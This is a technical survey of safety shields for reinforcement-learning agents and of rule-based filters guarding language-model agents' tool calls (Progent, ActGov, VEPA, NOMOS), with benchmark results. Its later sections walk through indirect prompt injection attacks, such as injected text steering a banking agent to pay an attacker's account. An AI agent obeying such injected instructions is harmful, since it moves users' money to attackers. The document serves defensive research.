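Rodríguez and colleagues describe two kinds of shield. The first follows a single winning strategy of the finite game and replaces any answer that doesn't produce the combination the strategy picks. If the strategy picks "q and r" whenever x is at least 10, this shield replaces the harmless 6 in the run above. The second accepts every combination that stays inside the game's winning region. The second interferes less but takes longer to compute.

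Simplifying the abstraction can also make a filter stricter. An adversarial environment never needs to choose an x of 8 or less, because 9 leaves the filter fewer options. Dropping the first row of the table therefore speeds up the computation without changing whether a filter exists. But the filter then treats an input of 0 as if it were 9 and rejects the answer 2 even when no requirement forbids it.

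When a shield has to replace a number, it can use the solver to find the permitted value closest to the agent's choice. But a solver called at every step may be slow or run out of resources on a small embedded computer, and it may return different values for the same formula. Rodríguez, Gorostiaga and Sánchez (2024), in *Predictable and Performant Reactive Synthesis Modulo Theories via Functional Synthesis*, avoid these calls by computing a function in advance for each row and combination. For the last row and "q and r", the function could return x itself.

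The shield paper compares its response times with those of the only earlier method for such data (Wu and colleagues, 2019), using that method's 13 specifications. The new shields took 0.157 milliseconds on average to produce a number, and the older method took 0.557. Finding the closest permitted number raised the new shields' average only to about 0.171. The older method also handles only linear arithmetic over the real numbers. The comparison involved no learned agent, so it measures only speed.

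### Where the problem becomes undecidable

To enforce "if x is below 10, the next y is above 9", a filter only has to remember whether x was below 10, but to enforce "y is always greater than the previous x", it has to remember the value of x itself. Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the second requirement as □(y > ◁x), where ◁x is the value of x one step earlier. They cite a result that synthesis from formulas of this kind is undecidable.

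A filter can meet this requirement easily by remembering x and answering x + 1. But no algorithm can determine, for every set of requirements with such comparisons, whether a filter exists. Intuitively, this is because requirements that carry numbers from one step to the next can describe a computer program, for instance by stating that a counter equals its previous value plus one. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop.

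Without comparisons across steps, the problem remains decidable if the theory is simple enough for the solver to settle every question of the form "is there an x for which every y fails?" The solver can do this for whole numbers with addition, and for real numbers with addition and multiplication. It cannot do this for whole numbers with unrestricted multiplication, which also made Menghi and colleagues' tables undecidable.

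Outside the decidable fragment, engineers can use a semi-decision procedure, which never gives a wrong answer but may run forever. For example, a program might search for ways the environment can win, trying longer and longer sequences of steps. If it finds one, no filter exists. If it is still searching after a day, the requirements may be realizable, or the environment may need more steps than the program has tried. A second program could search for a filter at the same time, but for some requirements neither would ever stop.

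Kim and colleagues want a definite answer for safety-critical systems, so they rewrite the requirements instead. When a robot moves, for example, numbers carry over from one step to the next, because its next position is its current position x plus its move a. Suppose the robot must not return to a region it has just left. They divide the line into finitely many regions and replace the exact equation with the weaker statement that if x + a lies in a region, the next position is in that region, so only the name of a region carries over.

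The rewriting works if the current values determine everything about the next step that the requirements mention. It can also make the check stricter, because the weaker statement allows the robot to land anywhere in the region. A filter that can handle every point in the region can handle the point where the robot actually lands, but the check may reject requirements that are realizable under the exact equation.

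### Robots that choose real numbers

Kim and colleagues tested their shields on a simulated robot that has to reach a target in an unknown environment. The robot measures distances in 23 directions and chooses how far to move and how much to turn. The collision rules forbid turning toward a side where an obstacle is too close and moving farther than the free distance ahead. With only these rules, the robot can keep moving back and forth, so a loop rule forbids repeating an action in the same place within a certain number of steps. This rule rounds places and actions to a grid.

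The loop rule can leave the robot without a permitted action. With a coarse grid of 3 and a memory of 100 steps, this happened in 336 of 500 test episodes. With a grid of 30 and the same memory, it happened in none of the 500 episodes, but the realizability check showed that it still can.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the check may be too cautious, because it includes combinations of sensor readings and remembered actions that a shielded robot may never reach. They ran the remaining tests with settings that had passed the check. Each entry below gives the share of 500 runs that reached the target, followed by the share that ended in a collision.

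| Agent | No shield | Collision rules | Collision and loop rules | Both, with the closest safe turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 87%, 3% | 87%, 0% | 90%, 0% | 92%, 0% |
| Partly trained | 85%, 4% | 85%, 0% | 87%, 0% | 87%, 0% |
| Fully trained, without its distance readings | 22%, 78% | 40%, 0% | 47%, 1% | 69%, 1% |

The shield works even for an agent that cannot detect obstacles, because the shield still gets the distance readings. The remaining 1% of collisions happened because the sensors measure only along fixed lines and can miss an obstacle between them. The proof covers only the readings, so it doesn't rule out a collision with an obstacle that the sensors miss.

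With training alone, the best five of 50 agents from a method designed for safety still collided in 5–9% of runs. In a second task, four simulated agents had to cross a shared space without coming too close to one another. The shield reduced violations from 35–49% to zero and raised success from 53–66% to at least 93%. The improvement is partly due to a weak baseline, because these agents had not been trained to avoid each other.

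### Shielding only where the agent is not proved safe

Checking every action takes time. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) reduce this time by proving that the agent itself is safe on part of its input space and switching the shield off there.

They trained more than 250 agents for each of two navigation tasks. In the simpler one, Particle World, none of the five best agents collided in 100 random trials. A verifier, which searches a neural network's whole input space for a violation, still found unsafe inputs for all five.

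To find out where an agent is safe, the method first splits the input space into regions and tests samples from each. It keeps splitting a region until it finds no unsafe samples there or gives up and labels the region unsafe. The verifier then tries to prove that the apparently safe regions are safe, and moves any it can't prove safe to the unsafe list. In Particle World, this left around 60,000 unsafe regions per agent, too many to search quickly at every step, so the method merges neighbouring regions. A merged region may include some safe inputs, which adds time but doesn't make the agent less safe.

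| Task | Slowdown with the shield always on | Slowdown with the shield only where needed | Share of steps on which the shield ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle World | 31 to 40 times | 13 to 22 times | 29 to 45% |
| Robot navigation | 4.4 to 4.8 times | 1.5 to 3.6 times | 1 to 62% |

Verification for Particle World took 1.4 to 2.3 hours per agent but has to be done only once. Corsi and colleagues skipped verification in the navigation task to save time. The safe regions there are based on sampling, so the guarantee is only probabilistic.

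The approach saves time but is less independent of the agent, because the map of safe regions is specific to one network. Engineers have to recompute the map whenever they retrain or replace that network. The approach also needs a network that a verifier can handle, and Corsi and colleagues point out that it is unclear how one would verify a large language model.

### Explaining why no filter exists

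When requirements are unrealizable, the automaton that describes the environment's counterstrategy may be too large to understand. Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, look for a short sequence of inputs that shows the problem. Their main example has the same form as the stricter requirements above, with smaller numbers:

- If x is below 2, the next y is above 1.
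- If x is at least 2, y is less than x in the same step.

The method writes out the requirements for k steps and uses a solver to look for inputs that defeat every possible sequence of answers. One step is not enough, because the environment can't break the first requirement until the second step. For two steps, the question is whether

∃x₀, x₁ ∀y₀, y₁: the answers break a requirement.

(∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for all".) The solver finds x₀ = 1 and x₁ = 2. The second answer must then be a whole number above 1 and below 2.

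Rodríguez and colleagues call this an unconditional explanation, because the same inputs win whatever the system answers. Often the explanation is conditional, because the environment has to react to earlier answers. In another of their examples, the environment first plays 7, and its next input depends on the system's answer, y. If y is negative, the next y must be above 9, so the environment plays 10, which requires the next y to be below 10. If y is zero or more, the next y must be at most 9, so the environment plays 18, which requires the next y to be above 18. The formula for such a strategy alternates quantifiers, ∃x₀ ∀y₀ ∃x₁ ∀y₁, and is usually much harder to solve.

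The requirements may be unrealizable even if the solver finds no unconditional explanation. If a safety requirement is unrealizable, a conditional explanation always exists, though it may take many steps. The two kinds can reveal different errors. In an example about a drone in wind, an unconditional explanation shows that the assumed turbulence is too strong for any flight path. A conditional explanation shows that the specification unrealistically lets the wind reverse direction from one step to the next. The designers can then restrict the wind in the model until a shield exists, provided the restriction holds for real wind.

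The experiments covered two versions each of eight industrial specifications. One method gave the numeric formulas directly to a solver, and the other applied Boolean abstraction first and then converted the answer back into numbers. For unconditional explanations of up to 100 steps, both took less than 25 seconds, including the abstraction. Conditional explanations took far longer. With up to 10 steps, the method with abstraction answered all 16 cases but took between 6 and 89 minutes for each, while the direct method answered 11. With up to 20 steps, the method with abstraction answered 8 cases and the direct method answered 3.

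### Fitting the numbers in a rule to past behaviour

The methods so far assume that someone has already chosen the numbers in the requirements. An expert may know that a robot should move fast only when it is confident the path is clear, but not whether "confident" should mean 90% or 95%. In *Rule-based Shielding for Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning* (Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli, 2021), a solver chooses the number based on a log of the robot's decisions.

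The robot in this case uses a planner that chooses each action by simulating possible futures and never produces a complete policy that an engineer could inspect. The expert supplies a template, such as "move fast when the probability of a clear path is at least t", and may add a hard condition, such as t ≥ 0.9. The solver then treats the log as a MAX-SMT problem, an SMT problem in which the solution must satisfy every hard condition and as many soft ones as possible. Agreement with each logged decision is a soft condition.

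Suppose the planner moved fast at probabilities of 0.70, 0.94, 0.96 and 0.98, and slowly at 0.60, 0.80 and 0.92. Any t above 0.92 and up to 0.94 matches every decision except the fast move at 0.70, while every other value conflicts with at least two. Of these equally good values, the method selects the one closest to the observed data, which is 0.94. The finished shield stops the planner from moving fast below that probability, though it can allow small deviations.

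Mazzi and colleagues deliberately gave the planner a wrong parameter that caused occasional bad decisions. The shielded planner performed better than the unshielded one, and it still did well when the log contained some of the bad decisions. This fits the design, because a few mistakes barely affect a rule that must match most of the log. A mistake the planner makes consistently would become part of the rule, unless one of the expert's hard conditions excludes it.

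### Limits from a proof that loosen with measurement

For a system with known physics, the limits can come from a safety proof instead. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, use the example of a train that must stop before a point e on the track. The train is at position x with speed v. It can accelerate at rate A or brake at rate B, and the controller makes a new choice at least every T seconds. The shield permits acceleration only if

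x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e.

The terms after x are the distance the train covers while accelerating for T seconds and the distance it then needs to stop. At 20 metres per second, with A and B both 1 metre per second squared and T one second, they add up to 20 + 0.5 + 220.5 = 241 metres.

Position and speed are numbers that carry over from step to step, so the algorithm for the decidable fragment does not apply directly. A person has to find an invariant, a condition that holds at the start, guarantees safety and stays true after any action the controller is permitted to take. Here, the invariant is that the train can still stop in time if it brakes now. A proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a proof, then verifies the invariant for all positions and speeds.

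The brakes and engine may not respond exactly as commanded. Feng and colleagues assume that a commanded acceleration u produces an actual acceleration of θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown. The shield uses lower and upper bounds on θ and an upper bound on φ, and a single proof covers all values of these bounds. Suppose the initial bounds are 0.8 and 1.2 for θ and 0.2 for φ. In the worst case, the train accelerates at 1.4 and brakes at 0.6, so it needs about 402 metres. If measurements narrow θ to between 0.95 and 1.05 and lower the bound on φ to 0.05, it needs about 268 metres.

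Feng and colleagues require that tighter bounds never turn a safe state into an unsafe one, so the shield can update the bounds without a new proof while the train is moving. The guarantee is probabilistic because the measurements are noisy, and it also depends on the assumed form of the response. If wet rails change θ during the journey, the earlier measurements no longer justify the tighter bounds.

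## From 2025: searching for conflicts and gaps in rules over a language-model agent's tool calls

When a language model acts through tools, each proposed action is a call that names a tool and fills in arguments, such as a recipient, an amount and a message. Rules can test these values, even though the text that led the model to make the call may be anything.

That text is also the main source of danger. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email or a web page, and the agent may follow them as if they came from the user. *MetaPermit* (2026) describes a test in which a user asks a banking agent to look through recent transactions and return a friend's overpayment for a dinner. The injected instruction is to send 0.01 to a different account, with the friend's account details in the subject line. The filter can't block the payment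 tool, because the user's task needs it, so it has to tell the two calls apart by their arguments and by where those arguments came from.

### Overlaps settled by precedence

Most filters for tool calls use a fixed precedence to settle conflicts between rules, as Cedar does. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) represents a policy as a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids one tool when its arguments meet certain conditions. These conditions can compare numbers, test whether a value is in a list or match text against a pattern. For each call, Progent checks the forbid rules for that tool, then the allow rules, and blocks the call if no rule applies. By default, the agent then receives an error message with an explanation of the refusal and an instruction to try something else.

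Progent therefore doesn't need to search for overlaps between allow and forbid rules. *MetaPermit* uses an ordered list in which earlier rules take precedence. *LEANGUARD* (2026) compiles its rules into the proof assistant Lean and divides them into permits, requirements and forbids. A permit can't override an applicable forbid or an unmet requirement. All of these designs can hide a mistaken rule in the way described earlier for firewalls and cloud policies.

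Progent lets an organization set a fixed generic policy for all tasks, in addition to the policy for the current task. If the generic policy explicitly allows or forbids a call, that decision stands. Otherwise the task policy applies. Shi and colleagues state that the combination can allow only calls that the generic policy already allows, but this doesn't follow from their procedure. Suppose the generic policy allows some reading tools and has no rule about payments. On its own it blocks payments by default, but a task policy that allows payments overrides that default. Their tests used a generic policy of this kind, which allowed read-only tools and forbade nothing.

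The procedure guarantees that a call stays blocked if the generic policy explicitly forbids it. A single policy that refuses by default also blocks calls that none of its rules cover, but once another policy can fill those gaps, it may allow them. An organization that wants to rule out payments therefore has to write a rule against them.

### Updates that widen the agent's permissions

Progent uses its solver to check policy changes. A language model writes a policy for each task from the user's request and the list of tools. The policy may need to change as the agent learns more, for example when it looks up an account number. But the model that proposes the change also reads the tools' output, which an attacker may control.

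Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ is a narrowing if A(P′) ⊆ A(P), and an expansion otherwise. For each tool, Progent uses the solver Z3 to search for arguments that P′ allows and P blocks. If Z3 proves that no tool has such arguments, Progent adopts P′ automatically. Otherwise the change needs approval. Cedar's analyser checks the same kind of inclusion.

Suppose the current policy allows payments of up to 100 euros to any account.

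- An update that allows up to 100 euros to the landlord's account only is a narrowing.
- An update that allows up to 200 euros to the landlord's account only is an expansion, even though it excludes every other recipient. The solver might return a payment of 150 euros to the landlord.

Between approvals, the set of allowed calls can only shrink. Shi and colleagues call this monotonic confinement.

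An update that narrows the policy can still do harm. If an attacker controls the page from which the agent takes the account number, the update may allow payments of up to 100 euros, but only to the attacker's account. This also narrows the current policy, so Progent accepts it without asking anyone. An update that allows no calls narrows every policy, so injected text might also halt the agent. The check keeps later policies within the limits of the initial one, but there is no earlier policy to check the initial one against.

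Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday tasks in banking, messaging, travel and office work with malicious instructions injected into the tool results. GPT-4o acted as the agent and wrote the policies. Attacks succeeded in 39.9% of cases without a defence and in 1.0% with Progent, and the agent completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it. On another benchmark, ASB, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded there used malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, AgentDojo attacks succeeded in only 6.8% of cases without Progent and in 0.5% with it.

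These figures measure how well a language model writes policies more than how well the solver check works. The tests simulated a careless user by approving every expansion automatically, which removes the guarantee of monotonic confinement. With updates switched off, the initial policy already brought the AgentDojo rate down to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the initial policy and each expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the solver saves the reviewer a lot of work.

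Shi and colleagues excluded two AgentDojo attacks that persuade the agent to book a different but legitimate hotel. The task permits such a booking, and rules about permissions can't detect that the agent chose it for a bad reason.

### Searching for a record that breaks an assertion

*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compares a policy with a list of security assertions, which state conditions the policy's verdicts must satisfy, rather than with the policy's predecessor. Comparing a policy with its predecessor can't reveal a fault that both share.

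ActGov describes each proposed call as a typed event, which is a set of records that each take one of finitely many values. A program computes some records directly, such as whether the call sends data out. A language model fills in others by choosing from a fixed list, such as whether a recipient came from the user or from untrusted content. The rest are logical combinations of these values.

The published catalogue contains 19 rules, of which 16 are active for one benchmark and 11 for another. Each rule refuses a call, requires approval for it or escalates it. ActGov allows a call if it lies within the permissions for the user's task and no rule is triggered, so every call has a verdict. The solver checks whether the rules let through any call they should stop.

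For each assertion A, the solver Z3 searches for a solution of

∃r, v: Domain(r) ∧ Policy(r, v) ∧ ¬A(r, v).

Here r is a combination of record values and v is a verdict. Domain(r) holds when r is legal, Policy(r, v) holds when the rules give r the verdict v, and ¬A(r, v) holds when that verdict for r violates the assertion.

Take the assertion "never allow a call that sends something to a recipient taken from injected content". Suppose the only rule refuses outgoing calls unless the user's task requires one. The solver then returns this counterexample:

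- the call sends something out: yes;
- the task requires an outgoing call: yes;
- source of the recipient: injected content;
- verdict: allow.

The attack on the banking agent is a case of this kind, because the user did ask for a payment. If the policy also blocks recipients taken from injected content, the formula has no solution and the solver returns "unsat" (unsatisfiable).

Before deployment, a language model drafts the rules from tool descriptions, harmless tasks and attacks that got through, then revises them using the solver's counterexamples. ActGov deploys the rules only once every query returns "unsat". The rules then stay fixed, and ActGov doesn't need the solver while the agent is running.

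### What "unsat" excludes

An "unsat" result covers only the assertions on the list and the situations that the records can describe. Zhang and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they claim it guarantees that the policy has no conflicting rules or exploitable loopholes.

The assertion above covers only outgoing calls, so it can hold even if the rules let injected text choose which file the agent deletes. To find that fault, someone has to add an assertion about deletions, and every other kind of harm needs its own assertion too.

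A loophole can also come from a detail that the records leave out. The published catalogue records the source of each argument but not the size of a payment, so no assertion over these records can limit the amount. If two amounts have the same kind of source, the rules can't distinguish a payment of 20 euros from one of 20,000.

An error in Domain(r) can also hide a fault. If Domain(r) excludes a combination that can occur, the solver never checks that combination. If its conditions contradict one another, every query returns "unsat", whatever the policy. Czerny and Heimdahl's checker had the opposite problem, raising false alarms because its model lacked true facts. Asking the solver to find one combination that satisfies Domain(r) would catch a complete contradiction, but not a domain that is too narrow.

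Another weakness is that a filter can satisfy any list of assertions about what must never be allowed by refusing everything. In AutoCedar's terms, such a list sets a ceiling on what the policy may allow but no floor for what it must allow. Overly strict rules show up only in tests of whether the agent can still do its work.

### ActGov on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Zhang and colleagues ran such tests on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark in which the agent often has to learn from outside material what to act on. The table gives the results with DeepSeek-v4-pro as the agent. "Own rules" were developed on the benchmark being tested, and "transferred rules" were developed on the other one.

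| Benchmark | Filter | Tasks completed without attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDyn | none | 76.7% | 72.9% | 8.6% |
| AgentDyn | ActGov, own rules | 60.0% | 51.1% | 0.7% |
| AgentDyn | ActGov, transferred rules | 10.0% | 7.5% | 0% |
| AgentDyn | Progent | 21.7% | 24.3% | 1.4% |
| AgentDojo | none | 87.8% | 83.9% | 6.1% |
| AgentDojo | ActGov, own rules | 75.5% | 71.3% | 0% |
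| AgentDojo | ActGov, transferred rules | 22.4% | 30.2% | 0% |
| AgentDojo | Progent | 81.6% | 79.9% | 0.8% |

With three other models as the agent, ActGov's own rules likewise allowed at most 0.7% of attacks on AgentDyn and none on AgentDojo. When there were no attacks, the rules lowered those agents' task completion rate on AgentDyn by at most 3.4 percentage points, compared with 16.7 points for DeepSeek. AgentDyn's attack rates come from only 280 test cases, half of its 560 attack cases, so 8.6% is 24 successful attacks and 0.7% is two.

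The comparison with Progent on AgentDyn is striking but not quite fair. GPT-5.5 wrote ActGov's rules over ten rounds, with human review, using the other half of the benchmark's attack cases. Each case pairs a user's task with an attack, so the same task can appear in both halves. Progent generated its policy from each user's request, without such preparation. Some of ActGov's rules also fit the benchmark closely. One stops the agent from reading a bank balance after a payment unless the task calls for it.

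Without this preparation, the transferred rules block every attack, but the agent completes only 10% of its tasks on AgentDyn. Zhang and colleagues reasonably describe their design as erring on the side of safety, but few companies would deploy such a filter. Human review also seems to help. When language models revised the rules over five rounds without it, using half of the training cases, the best of three rule sets let DeepSeek complete 53.3% of AgentDyn tasks, and the other two about 30%. All three kept the attack success rate at or below 0.7%, so measuring attacks alone would miss this difference.

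### Rejecting rules that conflict

ActGov's rules only restrict what the task permits, and Progent gives forbid rules priority, so neither system has to compare permissions with refusals. VEPA learns both allow and refuse rules while it runs and gives neither kind priority. Its verifier therefore rejects any policy in which an allow rule and a refuse rule can apply to the same event.

The process begins with an empty policy and repeats after each batch of events. Feedback reveals the correct verdict for some of the events. VEPA puts those that the policy got wrong or left undecided into a failure set and the others into a correct set. A language model then proposes a patch, which can add, delete, rewrite, split or merge rules. The verifier accepts the resulting policy only if it passes two tests:

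- It is well-formed, meaning that every condition uses a declared field, a supported comparison and values from that field's list.
- It is conflict-free for every event in the schema.

The verifier settles the second point by comparing rules in pairs, as in the overlap test from the 1990s.

Suppose the policy forbids sending confidential data to an external recipient, and a patch adds the rule "allow if the action is authorized". The verifier rejects the patch and returns a witness, an authorized action that sends confidential data to an external recipient. The language model receives the witness with its next request. It can limit the new rule to internal recipients or the old one to unauthorized actions. As with the refund rules, the verifier accepts either repair.

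VEPA chooses between such candidates by testing them on the labelled events. It scores each one on how many failures it repairs and on how well it preserves verdicts that were already correct. The search tries up to 30 patches per update and chooses the policy whose lower score is highest, so a policy that scores 0.7 on repairs and 0.8 on preservation beats one that scores 0.9 and 0.6. The labels give some evidence of faithfulness, which the verifier alone can't provide.

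The rules treat "unknown" as an ordinary value, so the rule "allow if the data is not confidential" also applies when nobody knows whether the data is confidential. This rule is well-formed, so the verifier accepts it unless it conflicts with another rule. Nguyen and colleagues instruct the model to exclude "unknown" explicitly from such conditions, but the verifier doesn't enforce this.

### How much evidence a rule needs

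A rule that conflicts with nothing may still be wrong about most future events, so VEPA keeps a verified rule inactive until enough labelled events support it.

Let q be the probability that a rule gives the wrong verdict on an event it covers. VEPA starts with the distribution Beta(1, 1), which makes every value of q between 0 and 1 equally likely. After s events that agree with the rule and c that contradict it, the distribution becomes Beta(1 + c, 1 + s). VEPA activates the rule when the median of this distribution is at most 0.05, meaning q is at least as likely to be below 0.05 as above it.

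With no contradictions, the probability that q is at most 0.05 is

1 − 0.95^(s+1).

For s = 12 this is 0.487, and for s = 13 it is 0.512. A rule therefore needs 13 supporting events to become active if it has no contradictions, 32 if it has one, and 51 if it has two. If a rule becomes active after 13 supporting events and the next event contradicts it, VEPA deactivates it until it has 32 supporting events.

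This requirement is fairly weak, because after 13 supporting events there is still a 49% probability, on the same assumptions, that the rule errs more than 5% of the time. Requiring 95% confidence would take 58 supporting events. Nguyen and colleagues chose the median so that the policy would grow quickly when feedback is scarce. The threshold can be stricter for allow rules than for refuse rules.

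The calculation is also too optimistic because VEPA tests a new rule on all past events, including the ones the language model derived it from. If the model writes a rule to fit 13 failures, those 13 events can immediately activate it. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a stricter version that counts only events set aside for testing or collected after the rule was written.

Keeping some rules inactive can't create a conflict, because any subset of a conflict-free rule set is also conflict-free. But it can create gaps, because an inactive rule may be the only one that covers an event. VEPA activates rules cautiously, which is compatible with its guarantee of no conflicts but makes completeness harder to reach.

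### Coverage and accuracy

VEPA abstains when no active rule applies, so its rules are not meant to be complete. Nguyen and colleagues tested it on three sets of recorded agent behaviour: ASSEBench-Safety (1,476 cases), ASSEBench-Security (817) and ATBench (1,000). After each round, the system received the correct verdict for half of the cases. In the last round, coverage of new events was 80% on ASSEBench-Safety and close to 90% on the other two.

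These percentages measure how often events in the tests met an active rule, not what share of all possible events the rules cover. An attacker would look for the events that seldom come up in normal use.

The tests measure accuracy by macro-averaged F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for the two verdicts, allow and refuse. Each verdict's F1 score combines how often the filter was right when it gave that verdict with how often it gave that verdict when it should have. A perfect score is 1. On the events its rules covered, VEPA scored 0.81 on ASSEBench-Safety, 0.02 above the next best method, and 0.76 on ATBench, 0.09 above the next best.

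Other tests mixed the three sets. The two main competitors, LiSA and AGrail, store what they learn as text, which a language model interprets for each decision.

| Test on the mixed data | VEPA | LiSA | AGrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 10% of the feedback labels are wrong | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Feedback on only 5% of events | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| 20 rounds | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
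| 30 rounds | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

VEPA's updates also reversed a smaller share of previously correct verdicts (3.8%) than those of LiSA (8.5%) or AGrail (7.5%).

The main tests may favour VEPA because its own rules determined which events counted. VEPA also performed best in a separate test that covered every event and used a language model to decide those outside the rules.

The scores are lower than the activation threshold would suggest. If the covered events are split fairly evenly between allow and refuse, as the full sets are, an F1 of 0.81 means nearly one verdict in five is wrong, although each active rule's median estimated error is at most 5%. Part of the difference may come from early rounds, because the score is cumulative. Reusing evidence probably contributes too, since it makes rules look better than they are. The 5% threshold is therefore not a reliable guide to the error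 rate in use.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed. Without the verifier, the final F1 fell by 0.13. It fell by 0.04 with a simpler search that kept only the latest candidate, and by 0.03 when verified rules became active immediately. These tests included all events and counted an abstention as an error, so the scores reflect coverage as well as accuracy. For the drop without the verifier, the experiment doesn't separate the harm done by conflicting rules from the harm done by malformed ones.

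### The refund rules in each system

The three systems prove different things about the same rules. Suppose the shop from the earlier example gave each system its original three refund rules, with the same yes/no fields.

VEPA's verifier would reject the rules and return a witness, such as the case of the woman with the kettle. Even after the shop had repaired the conflict and enough evidence had accumulated for the rules, VEPA would still abstain on the large refund to a verified customer who has returned nothing.

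Progent would accept the rules as they are. Like any deny-overrides filter, it would refuse both the kettle refund and the large one without alerting the shop to either problem.

ActGov's result would depend on the shop's assertions. If the only one is "never pay an unverified customer", the solver finds no violation, because refusals take priority. If the shop also asserts "always refund a small amount for a returned item", the solver returns the kettle case. The solver can therefore find this conflict only if someone has written an assertion for the requirement that the refusal overrides.

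| | Progent | ActGov | VEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the check compares | a new policy with the previous one | the policy with a list of assertions | the rules with one another |
| What a passed check proves | the new policy allows no additional calls | no legal combination of records violates a listed assertion | no event in the schema gets opposite verdicts |
| If rules disagree | the forbid rule wins | the restriction wins | the verifier rejects the policy |
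| If no rule applies | the filter refuses | the filter allows the call if the task's permissions cover it | the filter abstains |

None of the three checks requires the filter to leave the agent a permitted action. The shop's rule against any tool call before the customer is verified also blocks the verification tool, yet it could pass all three. As an update, it would count as a narrowing. It would not violate any assertion about what the filter must never allow, and it would conflict with another rule only if that rule explicitly permitted the verification tool.

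## Defects found in rules compiled from written policies

Many companies already have a written policy, and translating it into rules by hand takes an engineer's time at every revision, so several systems from 2025 and 2026 have a language model extract the rules. The model can easily produce a rule like the shop's ban on tool calls before verification, because "verify the customer before taking any action" is a sensible instruction to a human employee.

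Hand-written rules can be faulty too. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, wrote filter rules for the airline part of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which simulated customers ask an agent to change their bookings. The booking tools carry out any well-formed call, so a forbidden cancellation goes through without an error message. Four rules raised the share of tasks that GPT-4o-mini completed from 29.6% to 42.0%. Reddy and colleagues counted a block as wrong if the benchmark's reference solution contains the blocked call. The rule for cancellations was right all 161 times it fired, but the rule for baggage changes was right only 2 times out of 42, and the agent did slightly better without it.

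### How NOMOS turns a sentence into a rule

Yu and colleagues studied what goes wrong when a language model extracts rules from a policy and a program enforces them exactly as written. Their compiler, NOMOS, splits a policy into clauses and has a language model propose rules for each one. It then checks the proposed rules and discards those that fail. The rest are loaded into a filter that makes its decisions without a language model.

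Each rule lists the tools it guards, a predicate (a condition that is true or false at a given point in the conversation) and the sentence it came from. There are two types:

- A forbidden rule blocks a guarded call while its predicate holds. "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" becomes a rule that blocks the flight-update tool while the reservation's cabin is basic economy.
- A precondition rule blocks a guarded call until its predicate holds. The clause that requires the customer's explicit confirmation becomes a rule that blocks six tools until the customer has confirmed.

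When a fact is missing, a forbidden rule allows the call, but a precondition rule blocks it. The filter takes facts only from tool results and the user's messages, never from the agent's own statements. If these sources don't give the cabin, the forbidden rule doesn't apply and the change goes through. If they don't include a confirmation, the precondition rule blocks the call. The compiler therefore favors preconditions for clauses about confirmation and authorization.

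A call also goes through if no rule guards its tool. This default makes the filter complete, but any clause the compiler misses goes unenforced without warning. NOMOS extracted candidate rules from only 6 of the 8 sections of the airline policy and 8 of the 12 sections of τ²-bench's retail policy.

The rules can only block actions, so one rule can't allow an action that another blocks. The main danger is a rule that blocks too much or never works.

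The language model can't invent predicates. It has to choose them from a closed vocabulary that people prepare for each domain, with 34 predicates for airline, retail and telecom together. Each predicate comes with a program that evaluates it and with entries in two tables:

- "Enable" lists the tools that can clear the predicate, so that the rule stops blocking. For "user not authenticated", these are the two lookup tools that find a customer by email address or by name and zip code.
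- "Reads" lists the arguments that the predicate inspects. "Cabin is basic economy" reads the reservation number.

The model can only complete the phrase "block when" with a condition from a closed vocabulary, and the compiler derives the rule's type from that condition. In an earlier version, the model phrased rules freely and sometimes inverted them, blocking the case that the policy permits. Yu and colleagues report that this error disappeared with the closed vocabulary. Because the model's output varies between runs, it extracts the rules five times, and the compiler keeps only what most runs agree on.

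### Checking the authentication rule

Before the vote, a stage called RESOLVE checks each candidate rule in this order:

1. Reject the rule if its condition is not in the vocabulary.
2. Reject it if only certain tools can clear its predicate and the domain has none of them, because the rule would never stop blocking.
3. Remove tools that don't exist in the domain. A rule for "all tools" survives only if its predicate is of a kind that can apply to every tool.
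4. If the rule requires a confirmation, remove tools that only read data.
5. Remove tools that take none of the arguments the predicate reads.
6. Remove tools that can clear the predicate.
7. Reject the rule if no tools are left.

The retail rule that blocked its own authentication tools passes the first two checks because its condition is in the vocabulary and both lookup tools exist. The third check still lets the rule apply to all tools. The fourth doesn't apply because the rule doesn't require a confirmation, and the fifth doesn't repair the rule either. The sixth removes the two lookup tools from the rule. The rule that NOMOS finally enforced applies to ten other tools, so the agent can authenticate the customer and then continue.

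In the airline domain, the same rule fails the second check because that domain has no authentication tools. The fourth check also matters there, because one candidate rule required the customer's approval before the agent could look up a flight's status.

These steps only compare sets of names, so they need no solver and take milliseconds. Another step compares rules with one another and flags those that require contradictory states for the same tool, such as an order being both pending and delivered.

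### What the checks found

Yu and colleagues compiled the airline and retail policies with Gemma 4, an open-weight model with 26 billion parameters. The table counts candidates from all five extraction runs.

| | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 79 | 53 |
| Rule blocks the tool that would clear it | 0 | 4 |
| Confirmation rule guards read-only tools | 5 | 0 |
| Predicate reads an argument the tool doesn't take | 8 | 1 |
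| No tool in the domain can clear the predicate | 5 | 0 |
| Rule for "all tools" that can't be narrowed down | 11 | 2 |
| Total with a structural defect | 29 (36.7%) | 7 (13.2%) |
| Dropped for lack of a majority | 3 | 1 |
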